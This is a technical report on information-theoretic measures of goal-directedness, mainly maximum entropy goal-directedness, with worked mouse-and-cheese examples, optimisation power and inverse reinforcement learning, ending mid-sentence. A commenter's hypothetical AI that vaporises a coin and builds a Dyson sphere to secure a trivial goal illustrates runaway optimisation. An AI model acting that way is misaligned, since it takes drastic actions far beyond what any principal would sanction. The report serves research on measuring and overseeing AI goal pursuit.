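# Information-Theoretic and Maximum-Entropy Measures of Goal-Directedness

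## What these measures score, and the terms they use

A measure of goal-directedness is a formula that takes a description of how a system behaves and returns a number for how well the pursuit of some goal explains that behaviour. The system may be an animal, a thermostat, a computer program or a simulated mouse in a maze. This report gives most attention to maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which scores a goal by how much better predictions based on it are than random guesses. Other measures score how rare a good result is, how much a goal shortens the description of what a system did, or how much information a system uses and how much control it has.

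A yes-or-no test of goal-directedness loses a lot of information. A mouse that reaches its cheese eight times in ten lies between one that never misses and one that wanders at random, but such a test has to group it with one or the other. MacDermott and colleagues make this complaint about an earlier causal test by Kenton and others, which only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. They also want a graded measure so that companies and researchers can track how goal-directed their language models are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, describes a test protocol that uses levels of goal-directed behaviour as thresholds for managing risk. At level 0 a system only reacts; at level 1 it can restate a goal, but a user can easily redirect it; at level 2 it keeps to a goal within a single context or over a short horizon. The protocol describes these levels in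 words, while the measures below try to calculate degrees of goal-directedness from probabilities.

### Goals as a way of predicting

MEG's idea of a goal comes from the philosophy of mind. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. A person can trace the electricity through its circuits (the physical stance) or read its program and assume that it runs as written (the design stance). When the machine is too complicated for either, an opponent can still credit it with information about the board and the goal of winning, work out the best move, and expect that move (the intentional stance). Dennett also gave the example of a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict which way it will go without a theory of mouse brains.

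Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, admitted that the intentional stance works "at least a little bit" on clams, thermostats and even lightning, so it seems to apply to everything. He tested it on the lectern he was speaking from, supposing that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Anyone taking the stance would correctly predict that the lectern will stay put. But everybody knew that already, and Dennett had made up the beliefs and desires to fit. A correct prediction is therefore not enough to justify attributing a goal, and a measure has to count how much the goal adds to the predictions an observer could make without it. Dennett also held that a thermostat and a person differ in degree, though by a very large amount.

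In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett also asked that attributing a goal unify behaviour that a physiological account would not. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and a physiological account would show nothing that is common to all these cases and absent from other behaviour. Attributing a goal groups them together and permits predictions that we could not otherwise make. If a device has only one response to one input, there is very little for a goal to unify.

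None of this requires the system to be perfect. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) imagined two people betting on the next item in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a fair number of errors, while Brown uses a more complicated pattern that makes fewer. Dennett counts both patterns as real because both predict better than chance, and Jones may earn more because his is quicker to use. A measure of goal-directedness could work in much the same way, by turning the goal into a betting policy that allows for mistakes and scoring how much the policy wins.

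### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues use a simpler mouse example than Dennett's. The mouse starts at the centre of a row of squares, and a block of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. S is the cheese's side, D is the mouse's move, and T is whether it gets the cheese.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the system is supposed to favour. Here it gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A *policy*, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose this mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. Its *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that picks a side at random has an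 expected utility of 0, and one that always moves towards the cheese has an expected utility of 1.

Expected utility is unsuitable as the score because its units are arbitrary. Replacing +1 and −1 with +10 and −10 would raise the mouse's expected utility from 0.6 to 6 without making it want cheese any more. Probabilities don't have this problem, which is one reason these measures use ideas from information theory.

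### Surprise, in nats

Information theory gives an event of probability p a surprise of −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. A certain event has zero surprise, and rarer events have more. *Entropy* is the average surprise of a random quantity to someone who knows its true probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ p ln p

For the mouse's 80/20 choice this is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500 nats. For a 50/50 choice it is 0.693 nats, the most that two options can have. (With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the same two figures are 0.722 and 1 bit.)

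*Cross-entropy* is the average surprise of someone who predicts with probabilities q while the true ones are p: −Σ p ln q. It can never be lower than the entropy. The excess is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the extra surprise that comes from predicting with the wrong distribution. For the 80/20 mouse:

| Predicted chance of a move towards the cheese | Cross-entropy (nats) | Kullback–Leibler divergence (nats) |
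| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.545 | 0.044 |
| 99% | 0.929 | 0.429 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

An observer who is 99% sure this mouse will go toward what it likes predicts worse than one who tosses a coin, even though the first is right about what the mouse likes. If an observer allows for no errors, the first time the mouse goes the wrong way does more damage to the score than later successes can offset. Jones's error budget serves as this allowance for error, and any measure that predicts behavior from a goal needs some way to set one.

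The 0.193 in the top row can be read as a measure of evidence. Suppose the mouse moved towards the cheese in sixteen of twenty trials. That record is e^(20 × 0.193), or about 47, times as probable if the mouse follows the 80/20 policy as if it moves at random. (This factor slightly overstates the evidence if the observer settled on 80% only after counting the sixteen.) MacDermott and colleagues interpret their own score this way, as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Longer problems can therefore produce higher scores, because more evidence can accumulate.

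*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. An observer who has not seen the cheese gives left and right equal chances, so the entropy of D is 0.693 nats. Once the observer knows S, the entropy falls to 0.500, so the mutual information between S and D is 0.193 nats. This matches the number in the table because the mouse's moves, averaged over both sides, are 50/50, as a coin's would be. Mutual information does not distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it, so a mouse that ran away from the cheese 80% of the time would also get 0.193.

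### Diagrams and repeated choices

The variables in the example also affect one another in a particular order. A *causal Bayesian network* records this as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and a probability table for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it. Here S points to D, and both S and D point to T, so that

P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D given S) × P(T given S and D)

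The network is causal because it also gives the right answers when somebody intervenes. If an observer sees the mouse go left, the cheese was probably on the left, and the chance that the mouse got it is 0.8. If an experimenter instead puts the mouse on the left, the arrow from S to D no longer operates, the term P(D given S) drops out of the product, and the chance is 0.5. Pursuing a goal means having an effect on the world, so MacDermott and colleagues define their measure on graphs of this kind.

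A *causal influence diagram* (CID) is such a graph with its variables sorted into decisions, chance events and utilities. It leaves each decision's probability table blank, and a policy fills it in. To turn the network into a CID, an observer marks D as a decision, adds a utility that depends on T, and erases D's probability table, which describes what the mouse actually does. The diagram then shows what a mouse with that utility could have done, and a measure can be used to compare the actual mouse's behavior with those possibilities.

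For longer stretches of behaviour, the usual model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Reward* in an MDP is utility given at each step. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an MDP in which a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a grid to a goal square. The states were the squares, the actions were up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall left GPT-OSS-20B where it was. They ran it ten times on each of 300 random grids, estimated its policy by counting how often it took each action, and compared that estimate with the optimal policy.

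The share of optimal moves fell steadily as the grids got larger and the obstacles denser. Since the model and the kind of task stayed the same, the model probably had more trouble finding its way, rather than becoming less directed towards the goal. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may come from a lack of ability, and that behaviour alone may not distinguish this from the lack of a goal. The warning also applies to the 80/20 mouse, since a highly motivated mouse with a poor sense of smell can have the same policy as a less motivated mouse with a good one.

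### The choices behind every score

Every measure has to specify what to compare the system with, which goals to consider, and which variables to look at, because the opening question leaves these open. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, treats the need for these choices as a strength, because the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude instead that a score shows only the fit between a formal model and the system, and so cannot be considered objective. Dennett would probably have agreed in part, since he held that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it then predicts is a matter of fact.

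A second mouse shows how much depends on these choices. This one always goes left, wherever the cheese is.

The *baseline* is the goalless behaviour with which a measure compares the system, usually uniformly random action. Against a uniformly random baseline, the hypothesis that this mouse wants to be on the left gains 0.693 nats per move, the maximum for two options. It gains nothing against a baseline that already includes the mouse's habit of turning left. Similarly, a lectern that stays put appears highly goal-directed if the baseline assumes that furniture moves at random.

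The *utility class* is the set of utility functions a measure may use to explain the behaviour. If cheese is the only candidate, the left-turning mouse scores zero, because a preference for cheese does not help predict its moves. If the class also includes a preference for the left side, the mouse gets the maximum score. Sometimes the observer has one goal in mind, but sometimes the observer only suspects a general kind of goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in an unknown direction. The observer then has to search a set of candidates, and the set needs limits because any behaviour fits some utility function.

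Some measures don't use a utility class. Empowerment is the maximum information that a system's actions can transmit to its later sensory input, and measures of autonomy score how far a system's own state, rather than its surroundings, determines what it does next. These measures can show that a system has control or independence, but not what goals it uses them for.

The last choice is which variables to observe, and in particular which ones the candidate utility functions may depend on (the *target variables*). If T is the only target variable, the left-turning mouse scores zero again, because it gets the cheese half the time, just like a mouse that chooses by coin toss. It can score above zero only if the target variables include its position. How finely an observer describes the variables also matters. Describing the first mouse's moves as "towards" and "away", as MacDermott and colleagues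 do when they introduce the example, reduces the mutual information between S and D from 0.193 to zero, because that mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 whichever side the cheese is on. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure may give a misleadingly low score to a system that is strongly directed at something nobody thought to include.

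## Optimisation power: how rare is a result this good?

Once an observer has settled on a goal, a baseline and a list of outcomes, the simplest way to get a score is to count. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, began from the thought that if we know what a capable agent prefers, we should expect the world to end up somewhere high in its ranking of outcomes. To put a number on how high, rank the outcomes by preference, find the share that are at least as good as the one that happened, and take minus the base-2 logarithm. If some outcomes are likelier than others to begin with, use their total baseline probability as the share:

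OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Optimisation power (OP) is −log₂ P, where P is the probability of getting a result at least as good without any optimisation. The second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, and the best scores 3. If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, the result scores 10 bits. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because these probabilities quickly become tiny. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random shuffles of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

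The score is the surprise of getting a result at least this good, not of getting the exact result. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a surprise of 30 bits, so an observer who ranked the sequences afterwards could give the top rank to the one that came up and credit the coin with 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore required that stating the preference shorten the total description of what the observer sees.

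He also treated the score as evidence, since it measures how surprised someone would be by the result if they believed no optimiser was present. A reader's comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared this to the usual mistake with p-values. If every optimiser of the relevant kind achieves at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The observer also has to ask how likely the result is if there is an optimiser. Ten bits gives a likelihood ratio of 1,024 to 1 against chance only if the alternative is a process that always lands in the top 1/1,024 of outcomes and is otherwise random.

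### Only the order counts

The formula uses utilities only to identify which outcomes are at least as good as the achieved one. Multiplying every utility by ten, or changing the utilities in any other way that preserves their order, does not change the score. The score therefore does not depend on the arbitrary units that made expected utility unsuitable.

But Yudkowsky's formula also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Matt MacDermott, first author of the MEG paper, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel examined this in two 2023 posts, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* and *Optimisation Measures*. They argue that coming second out of three should count for more when second is nearly as good as first than when it is barely better than third. The formula gives log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits in both cases.

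They also gave a case where the scores go wrong. Three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action makes the middle outcome certain, and another is a coin toss between the worst and the best. To score an action, average the scores of the outcomes it leads to:

| Action | Expected utility | Average optimisation power (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the middle outcome certain | 3 | 0.58 |
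| Leave the default alone | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Toss a coin between worst and best | 2 | 0.79 |

The two columns rank the actions in exactly opposite orders. The coin toss is worse than doing nothing and gets the top score. Doing nothing also scores well above zero, because some of the default's outcomes are good ones. (For the mouse, getting the cheese scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0, so the 80/20 mouse averages 0.8 bits and a mouse that moves at random averages 0.5.)

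MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added the averaging, and Yudkowsky might not accept it. For plans with uncertain results, he suggested measuring how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans, which requires utilities, not just an ordering. Alex Altair defends using only an ordering. He argues that optimisation is just a state moving up an ordering, as in gradient descent, and that only an agent choosing between gambles needs to know how much better one state is than another. If he is right, the table doesn't count against Yudkowsky's formula as a measure of optimisation. It is still a serious objection to using the formula to measure goal-directedness, because animals and programs choose between gambles all the time.

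### Which outcomes, and compared with what

Toby, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, compared outputting ten million identical bits with outputting ten million bits that make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings solve the first task, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings solve the second, so it scores lower, even though it is much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really would be harder for a searcher who could only try strings and be told "yes" or "no". It seems easy because a person sees the short program at once. He concluded that impressiveness is more complicated than optimisation power and depends on human minds.

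A longer list of possible outcomes can also inflate the score. Suppose the goal is to find the shortest program that prints the human genome. As a commenter noted, it probably makes no difference to the search whether the list includes programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten. But if the observer counts every program equally, the longer list adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same program. The commenter suggested a baseline that gives shorter programs more weight (a Solomonoff prior), so that the additional programs hardly matter. The choice of programming language still affects the weights, but it changes the score much less.

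The harder question is which baseline to use. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the baseline can be what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. If the baseline is a mouse that moves at random, getting the cheese scores 1 bit, but if it is a mouse that stays where it is, the score is infinite because that mouse never reaches the cheese.

A reader of that post made a similar point with tacos. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but a plain count of possible worlds gives both the same score. A realistic baseline fixes this only if the observer already knows how unlikely tacos are in deserts, and the reader thought that finding this out was basically the whole problem. Another reader worried that the more an observer knows about a system, the less its results will surprise them, until nothing counts as an optimiser. The reply was that surprise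 is measured by supposing that no optimiser is present, whatever the observer actually believes. This answers the worry, but the observer still has to say what the world would be like without the optimiser.

Yudkowsky noticed that people also judge solutions against their own baselines. They give almost no credit to solutions that seem obvious to a human, although a chimpanzee might never find them. He thought people in 2008 said AI had made no progress partly because they were measuring it from the level of a human's effortless guesses.

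### Luck, and goals that are easy to reach

A lottery player who wins at odds of 1,024 to 1 scores 10 bits by luck alone. Repeating the trial corrects for this, since the average score over many tickets is only about 0.01 bits. A single trial can't distinguish a mouse that tossed a coin from one that smelled the cheese, because both score 1 bit when they get it. Selecting the best result from many attempts makes the problem worse. If 1,024 people each make one random attempt, the chance that at least one of them scores 10 bits or more is about 63%, and the formula doesn't account for the number of attempts.

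An unlucky sample can also make an optimiser look weaker than it is. One commenter imagined a solver that leaves an eight-state puzzle in either the best state (3 bits) or the second best (2 bits), with unknown probabilities. If it reaches the best state once in three attempts, it averages 2.33 bits, but its true success rate could be about 40%, or 99.99% with bad luck. The commenter also found it odd that a solver should gain power by solving the puzzle again, since the bits from separate attempts add up. Dividing by the number of attempts fixes this, but the true success rate is still uncertain.

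Ranking whole policies, as Yudkowsky suggested for plans, removes the luck of a single trial. Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness does this. The score still depends on the choice of baseline. If the possible mice have every probability of moving towards the cheese from 0 to 1, all equally likely, then one mouse in five does at least as well as the 80/20 mouse, which scores 2.32 bits. If the only possible mice are the four that follow a fixed rule (towards, away, always left, always right), the 80/20 mouse scores 2 bits, the same as a mouse that never misses.

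A system can also be lucky in what it starts with. If the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, he can bring about things that Einstein can't. Yudkowsky accepted that power and intelligence differ in such cases, and reserved "intelligence" for optimising efficiently across many domains.

The opposite error occurs when the baseline often reaches the best outcome anyway. A system can score at most −log₂ of the baseline probability of its favourite outcome, which is 0.15 bits if that probability is 90%. A commenter imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell that captures a star's energy) to power its search for any sign that it was tricked. Despite this devotion to its goal, it scores at most about 1 bit. A low score may therefore only mean that the goal was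 easy.

### Utility as a code for the world

Yudkowsky's bits measure how small a target the system hit. John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) derives bits from utilities instead, using codes. An efficient code gives common outcomes short descriptions and rare outcomes long ones, and the ideal length for an outcome of probability p is its surprise, −ln p nats. If a code is written for a world that probably contains a house, a pile of lumber takes a long description and a finished house a short one, so a builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description of the world.

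To do this for any utility function u, give each outcome a probability that grows exponentially with its utility:

Q(x) = e^(αu(x)) / Z

Here α is any positive number, and Z is the sum of e^(αu) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Q doesn't describe what will happen. It describes a world in which good outcomes are common. The length of an outcome's description under Q is

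−ln Q(x) = ln Z − αu(x)

Now average over what actually happens under some policy. The average length is ln Z minus α times the expected utility. Z is the same whatever the policy, so the policy with the highest expected utility is also the one that gives the shortest average description. Here are the mice again, with α = 1:

| Mouse | Expected utility at ±1 | Average length at ±1 (nats) | Average length at ±10 (nats) |
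| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always towards the cheese | 1 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Towards it 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.527 | 4.000 |
| At random | 0 | 1.127 | 10.000 |

The 80/20 mouse saves 0.6 nats compared with the random one, which is exactly its expected utility. If the utilities were ten times larger, it would save 6 nats. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the general objection that, although the equivalence is exact, the extra bits are just extra utility and scale with the observer's choice of units. The equivalence therefore doesn't give a measure of optimisation in bits.

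The equivalence also doesn't identify which systems have goals, because it holds for every utility function on a finite set of outcomes, including one made up to fit a lectern's behaviour. Wentworth noted in a reply that there needn't be an optimiser at all. One model describes the world as an observer sees it, and another, Q, describes what the world is moving towards.

Wentworth wanted it to give a better understanding of utility, and to some extent it does. The average length is the entropy of what happens plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q, so maximising utility means minimising the sum of the two, by making the world more predictable, more like Q, or both. The two parts are 0.500 and 0.027 for the 80/20 mouse, and 0 and 0.127 for the perfect mouse. The perfect mouse therefore resembles Q less than the fallible one does, but its average length is shorter because its outcome is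 certain. "Make the world look like the model" is an accurate description only when the entropy is fixed. Wentworth showed that one can always fix it by adding variables to the description, so that all the randomness happens under every policy and the policy only decides which part of it affects the outcome.

Daniel Kokotajlo asked what happens with unbounded goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, since a description can't be shorter than zero. For these goals Z is infinite, and so is the length of every description. Wentworth's answer was to cap the number of paperclips, compare the description lengths of two outcomes, and then raise the cap. The part that becomes infinite is the same for both and cancels, leaving a finite difference that again depends only on the difference in utility.

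Another reader, localdeity, imagined a world of 100 bits whose owner dislikes a quarter of the states and is content with the rest. Getting what the owner wants shortens the description only to 99.58 bits, however much the owner cares. Wentworth thought this was correct, because a target that large is easy to hit. The same possible problem arises with the coin-vaporising AI.

Wentworth guessed that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had probably said all this already. MacDermott confirmed in a comment that Friston's theory of active inference turns preferences into probabilities in the same way, and adds a term for the information an agent expects to gain.

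### Attempts at a better formula

A natural repair to Yudkowsky's measure is to replace the share of probability with a share of utility. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried this, measuring every utility from the worst outcome and using the fraction of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the achieved one. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits. The second best scores 0 whatever its utility, so the repair fails to make the score depend on how good that outcome is, which was its purpose.

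MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected it for another reason, that adding an impossible but terrible outcome changes the score. They say this can make the score arbitrarily low, but their own formula seems to give the opposite result. Under it, adding an outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits, almost exactly Yudkowsky's original figure. The objection holds in either direction, because an outcome that can't happen shouldn't affect the score.

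Altair's 2012 proposal, adapted to a single choice, divides the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the default expected utility. For the 80/20 mouse, that is 0.6 divided by 0, which is undefined. Adding 1 to both utilities makes the result 0.6, and adding 10 makes it 0.06.

*Optimisation Measures* proposes that a good formula should change smoothly with its inputs, ignore the scale and zero point of utility, give zero when expected utility doesn't change, and rise whenever expected utility rises. It should also score a mixture of two actions as the average of their scores. The paper proves that any formula with all these properties is the change in expected utility from the default, divided by some choice of scale. For instance, dividing the mouse's gain of 0.6 by the gap of 2 between cheese and no cheese gives 0.3. The paper takes this as moderately strong evidence that no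 *interesting* measure meets all the conditions, though a cleverer choice of scale might still provide one.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the post reports, drops the averaging condition. It scores an action by the smallest change to the default, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that would achieve at least as high an expected utility. In the three-outcome example, making the middle outcome certain is a drastic change, but shifting the default's probabilities from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 gives the same expected utility of 3. The action therefore scores only the 0.14 bits of that smaller shift. For actions that make things worse, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel subtract the change needed to get back to the default's expected utility, so the coin toss scores −0.02 bits. The scores now rank the actions in the same order as expected utility.

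A lucky result also doesn't raise the score, because the formula takes the probabilities of outcomes as its input, not the outcome that happened. It therefore can't score a single outcome, and somebody still has to supply the default. A mouse that never misses gets an infinite score, because the formula measures the divergence from the default to the new distribution. Measured in the other direction, the divergence would be 0.69 nats for that mouse and 0.193 nats for the 80/20 mouse, as in the earlier table. That direction is closer to how MEG works, since MacDermott and colleagues score how well a goal predicts a policy, not how rare its results are.

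In a reply to *Optimisation Measures*, one reader questioned the conditions with an example. A person who only wants money could take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job would earn them more. Any formula that rises with expected utility must rate the job as more optimisation, although the robbery is harder to pull off. The answer was that we may only want to credit *useful* optimisation, and not be very impressed by a difficult feat that gets the person little of what they want. That seems right for a measure of goal-directedness, but someone who wants to know what a system is capable of would probably care about the robbery.

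## Maximum entropy goal-directedness toward a known utility function

An observer who thinks the mouse wants cheese still has to decide how often it will go the wrong way. In the table of predictions for the 80/20 mouse, predicting no errors led to infinite surprise, and predicting 20% errors gave the best result. MEG turns the goal into a family of predictions, one for each level of competence, and computes the score from the one that best fits the behaviour.

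### The most random policy that does this well

The family rests on the *principle of maximum entropy*, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. When several probability distributions fit what an observer knows, the observer should use the one with the highest entropy, because choosing any other would add an assumption. MacDermott and colleagues apply this to policies. The observer supposes that the mouse earns some expected utility, say 0.6, and asks which policy to expect. Many policies earn 0.6:

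| Chance of getting cheese on the left | Chance of getting cheese on the right | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 0.500 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.468 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.337 |

The top row has the highest entropy. An observer who predicted either of the other rows would also have to assume that the mouse does better on the left, and wanting cheese gives no reason to expect that.

Entropy here means *causal entropy*, which is a sum with one term per decision. Each term is the entropy of the mouse's choice given what it has observed by then, averaged over the situations it gets into.

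To build the family, find every expected utility that some policy can attain (for this mouse, anything from −1 to 1), and for each value find the policy with the highest entropy. MacDermott and colleagues include every level so as not to assume that only optimal agents have goals. When there is a single decision, all these policies have the same form:

π_β(d given s) = e^(β × E[U given d, s]) / (the sum of the same expression over all options)

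This is the *soft-optimal policy*, and β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the policy is uniformly random, and as β grows it concentrates on the best option. When β is negative, worse options are more likely. The mouse's utility is +1 for going towards the cheese and −1 for going away, so it goes towards the cheese e^(2β) times as often as away from it. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time does so four times as often as it goes away, so e^(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

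Under this model, mistakes that lose less utility are more common. Suppose someone can press one of three buttons, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, and gets an average utility of 3. The soft-optimal policy presses them 16%, 36% and 48% of the time. A simpler model, in which the person presses the best button 60% of the time and each of the others 20%, gives the same average utility but has less entropy (0.950 nats against 1.013), because it assumes the two mistakes are equally likely, which the utilities don't justify.

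*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) gives another justification, which doesn't appeal to assumptions. It proves that predicting the policy with the most causal entropy minimises the worst-case surprise. In the mouse example, an observer who predicts 80% on both sides has an average surprise of 0.500 nats whichever policy in the table the mouse follows. Predicting 90% on the left and 70% on the right lowers the surprise to 0.400 if the mouse's policy is 100/60, but raises it to 0.670 if the policy is 60/100. Predicting 100/60 risks infinite surprise, because it gives zero probability to a mistake on the left.

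### The score

MEG is the expected log-probability that the best member of the family gives to the mouse's choices, minus what uniform guessing would give:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( ln π_maxent(D given its observations) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum is taken over the decisions D, n is the number of options at each one, and the maximum is taken over the family. The mouse's actual policy π generates the choices, and π_maxent only predicts them.

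For the 80/20 mouse the best predictor has β = ln 2. Its expected log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Uniform guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. For the mouse that never misses, the best predictor is the limit as β goes to infinity. It gives every choice a probability of 1, so the score is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69. (MacDermott and colleagues label the predictor for the 80/20 mouse with u = 0.8, which is its success rate. Its expected utility is 0.6.)

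An observer often has a record of behaviour but no access to the policy behind it. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over the recorded trajectories, and call the result an unbiased and consistent estimate of the score. It is consistent, meaning that it converges on the right value as the record grows, but it is biased upwards because β is chosen to fit the same data. For example, a mouse that moves at random has a true score of 0, but a single observation of it gives an estimate of 0.69 nats. If the mouse goes towards the cheese, the predictor with infinite β fits perfectly, and if it goes away, the predictor with β at minus infinity does. For a random mouse with two options, the bias is roughly 1/(2N) nats after N trials, or about 0.025 after twenty.

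### Three properties

Replacing the utility function U with aU + b, where a is not zero, leaves maximum entropy goal-directedness unchanged. Policies that had the same expected utility before the change still do afterward, so the most random policy among those with expected utility 0.6 is also the most random among those with 0.6a + b under the new function. The family of predictors is therefore the same, and so is every score. Doubling the utilities, for example, only halves the β that fits best. This avoids the problem that ruled out expected utility as a score.

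The score lies between 0 and the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision. The family always includes the uniform policy, because no policy has more entropy. Using the uniform policy as the predictor gives 0, so the maximum over the family is at least 0. The upper bound holds because a log-probability is never above 0, so a predictor can improve on uniform guessing by at most ln n per decision. A uniformly random policy scores exactly 0, because no predictor does better on average than the true probabilities, which in this case are uniform.

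A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal policy. It must then be deterministic, and it is also the maximum-entropy policy at its level of expected utility because no other policy earns as much. Ties between optimal policies lower the score. A mouse that always gets cheese scores ln 3 = 1.099 if one of three rooms has cheese, but only ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.405 if two do, even if it enters the same room every time. This seems right to me as a way to weigh evidence, because an agent is more likely to follow an optimal policy by accident when there are many of them.

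A system scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes its chance of getting the cheese, every policy has the same expected utility. The family of maximum entropy policies then contains only the uniform policy, which has no advantage over uniform guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard object to how the measure treats some cases of this kind, such as a grid with no cheese.

### Inferring a goal and scoring one

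Ziebart and colleagues developed the method for a different problem, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which means inferring an expert's reward function from observed behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of the differences between these functions never affect the optimal policy, but others do, perhaps only in states the expert never visited.

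Maximum causal entropy IRL infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. The observer picks some features of the situation, such as whether the mouse has cheese and how far it has walked, and averages them over the demonstrations. Among all the policies that produce the same averages, the observer chooses the one with the most causal entropy. This policy is soft-optimal for a weighted sum of the features, which the observer takes to be the reward function. An algorithm can find the weights by adjusting them repeatedly. For example, if the expert gets more cheese than the current model policy does, the algorithm raises the weight on cheese.

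The entropy has to be causal because the expert can't use information from the future. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a choice between a long, safe path to a goal and a shortcut that may end somewhere bad. Maximising the entropy of the whole trajectory biases the model towards the shortcut, because the shortcut's uncertain ending adds entropy. Causal entropy avoids this bias by counting only the randomness in the choices.

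Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum causal entropy model on a simulated helicopter. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller and recorded five flights of 100 time steps. An older method, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal, learned a poor controller, because no optimal flight under any cost function matched the noisy ones. The maximum causal entropy model matched the demonstrators' average performance by design, and the optimal controller for the costs it learned did at least as well as the demonstrators, and often better. This is one simulated task with noise that the researchers added themselves, but it shows how a method that assumes optimal demonstrations can fail when they are noisy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to games with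 so many players that each responds to the crowd as a whole.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how well a given goal fits an agent's behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the goal that fits best. IRL matches several features with one policy and can only return a reward that is a weighted sum of those features. MEG works with any utility function, linear or not, and uses a family of policies, each with a single constraint on expected utility.

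A natural shortcut would be to put the utility function straight into the IRL formula, in effect fixing β at 1, and measure how well the resulting policy predicts. People often do this with neural-network reward functions, but the result depends on the units:

| Mouse | Log-probability, utilities ±1 | Log-probability, utilities ±2 | MEG, either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always towards the cheese | −0.127 | −0.018 | 0.693 |
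| Towards it 80% of the time | −0.527 | −0.818 | 0.193 |

With utilities of ±1 the formula predicts a move towards the cheese 88% of the time, and with ±2 it predicts 98%. Doubling the utilities therefore raises the score of the perfect mouse but lowers that of the 80/20 mouse. MacDermott and colleagues give scores of −0.13 and −0.018 for "the mouse" and compare them with its MEG of 0.19, but the first two figures belong to the perfect mouse and the last to the 80/20 mouse. Their objection, that the score depends on the scale of the utilities, holds for both mice. The scores in the ±1 column are the negatives of the description lengths from Wentworth's code, because that code is the same formula with α in place of β. Description length therefore also depends on the scale of the utilities and fails as a measure for that reason.

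### Only expected utility counts

In an MDP, the score depends on the policy only through its expected utility. The derivation is ours and builds on a formula that Gleave and Toyer use to connect IRL with maximum likelihood.

With several decisions in a row, the soft-optimal policy needs a value for each action that takes account of later steps. Call it Q_t(s, a), for action a in state s at step t, and define

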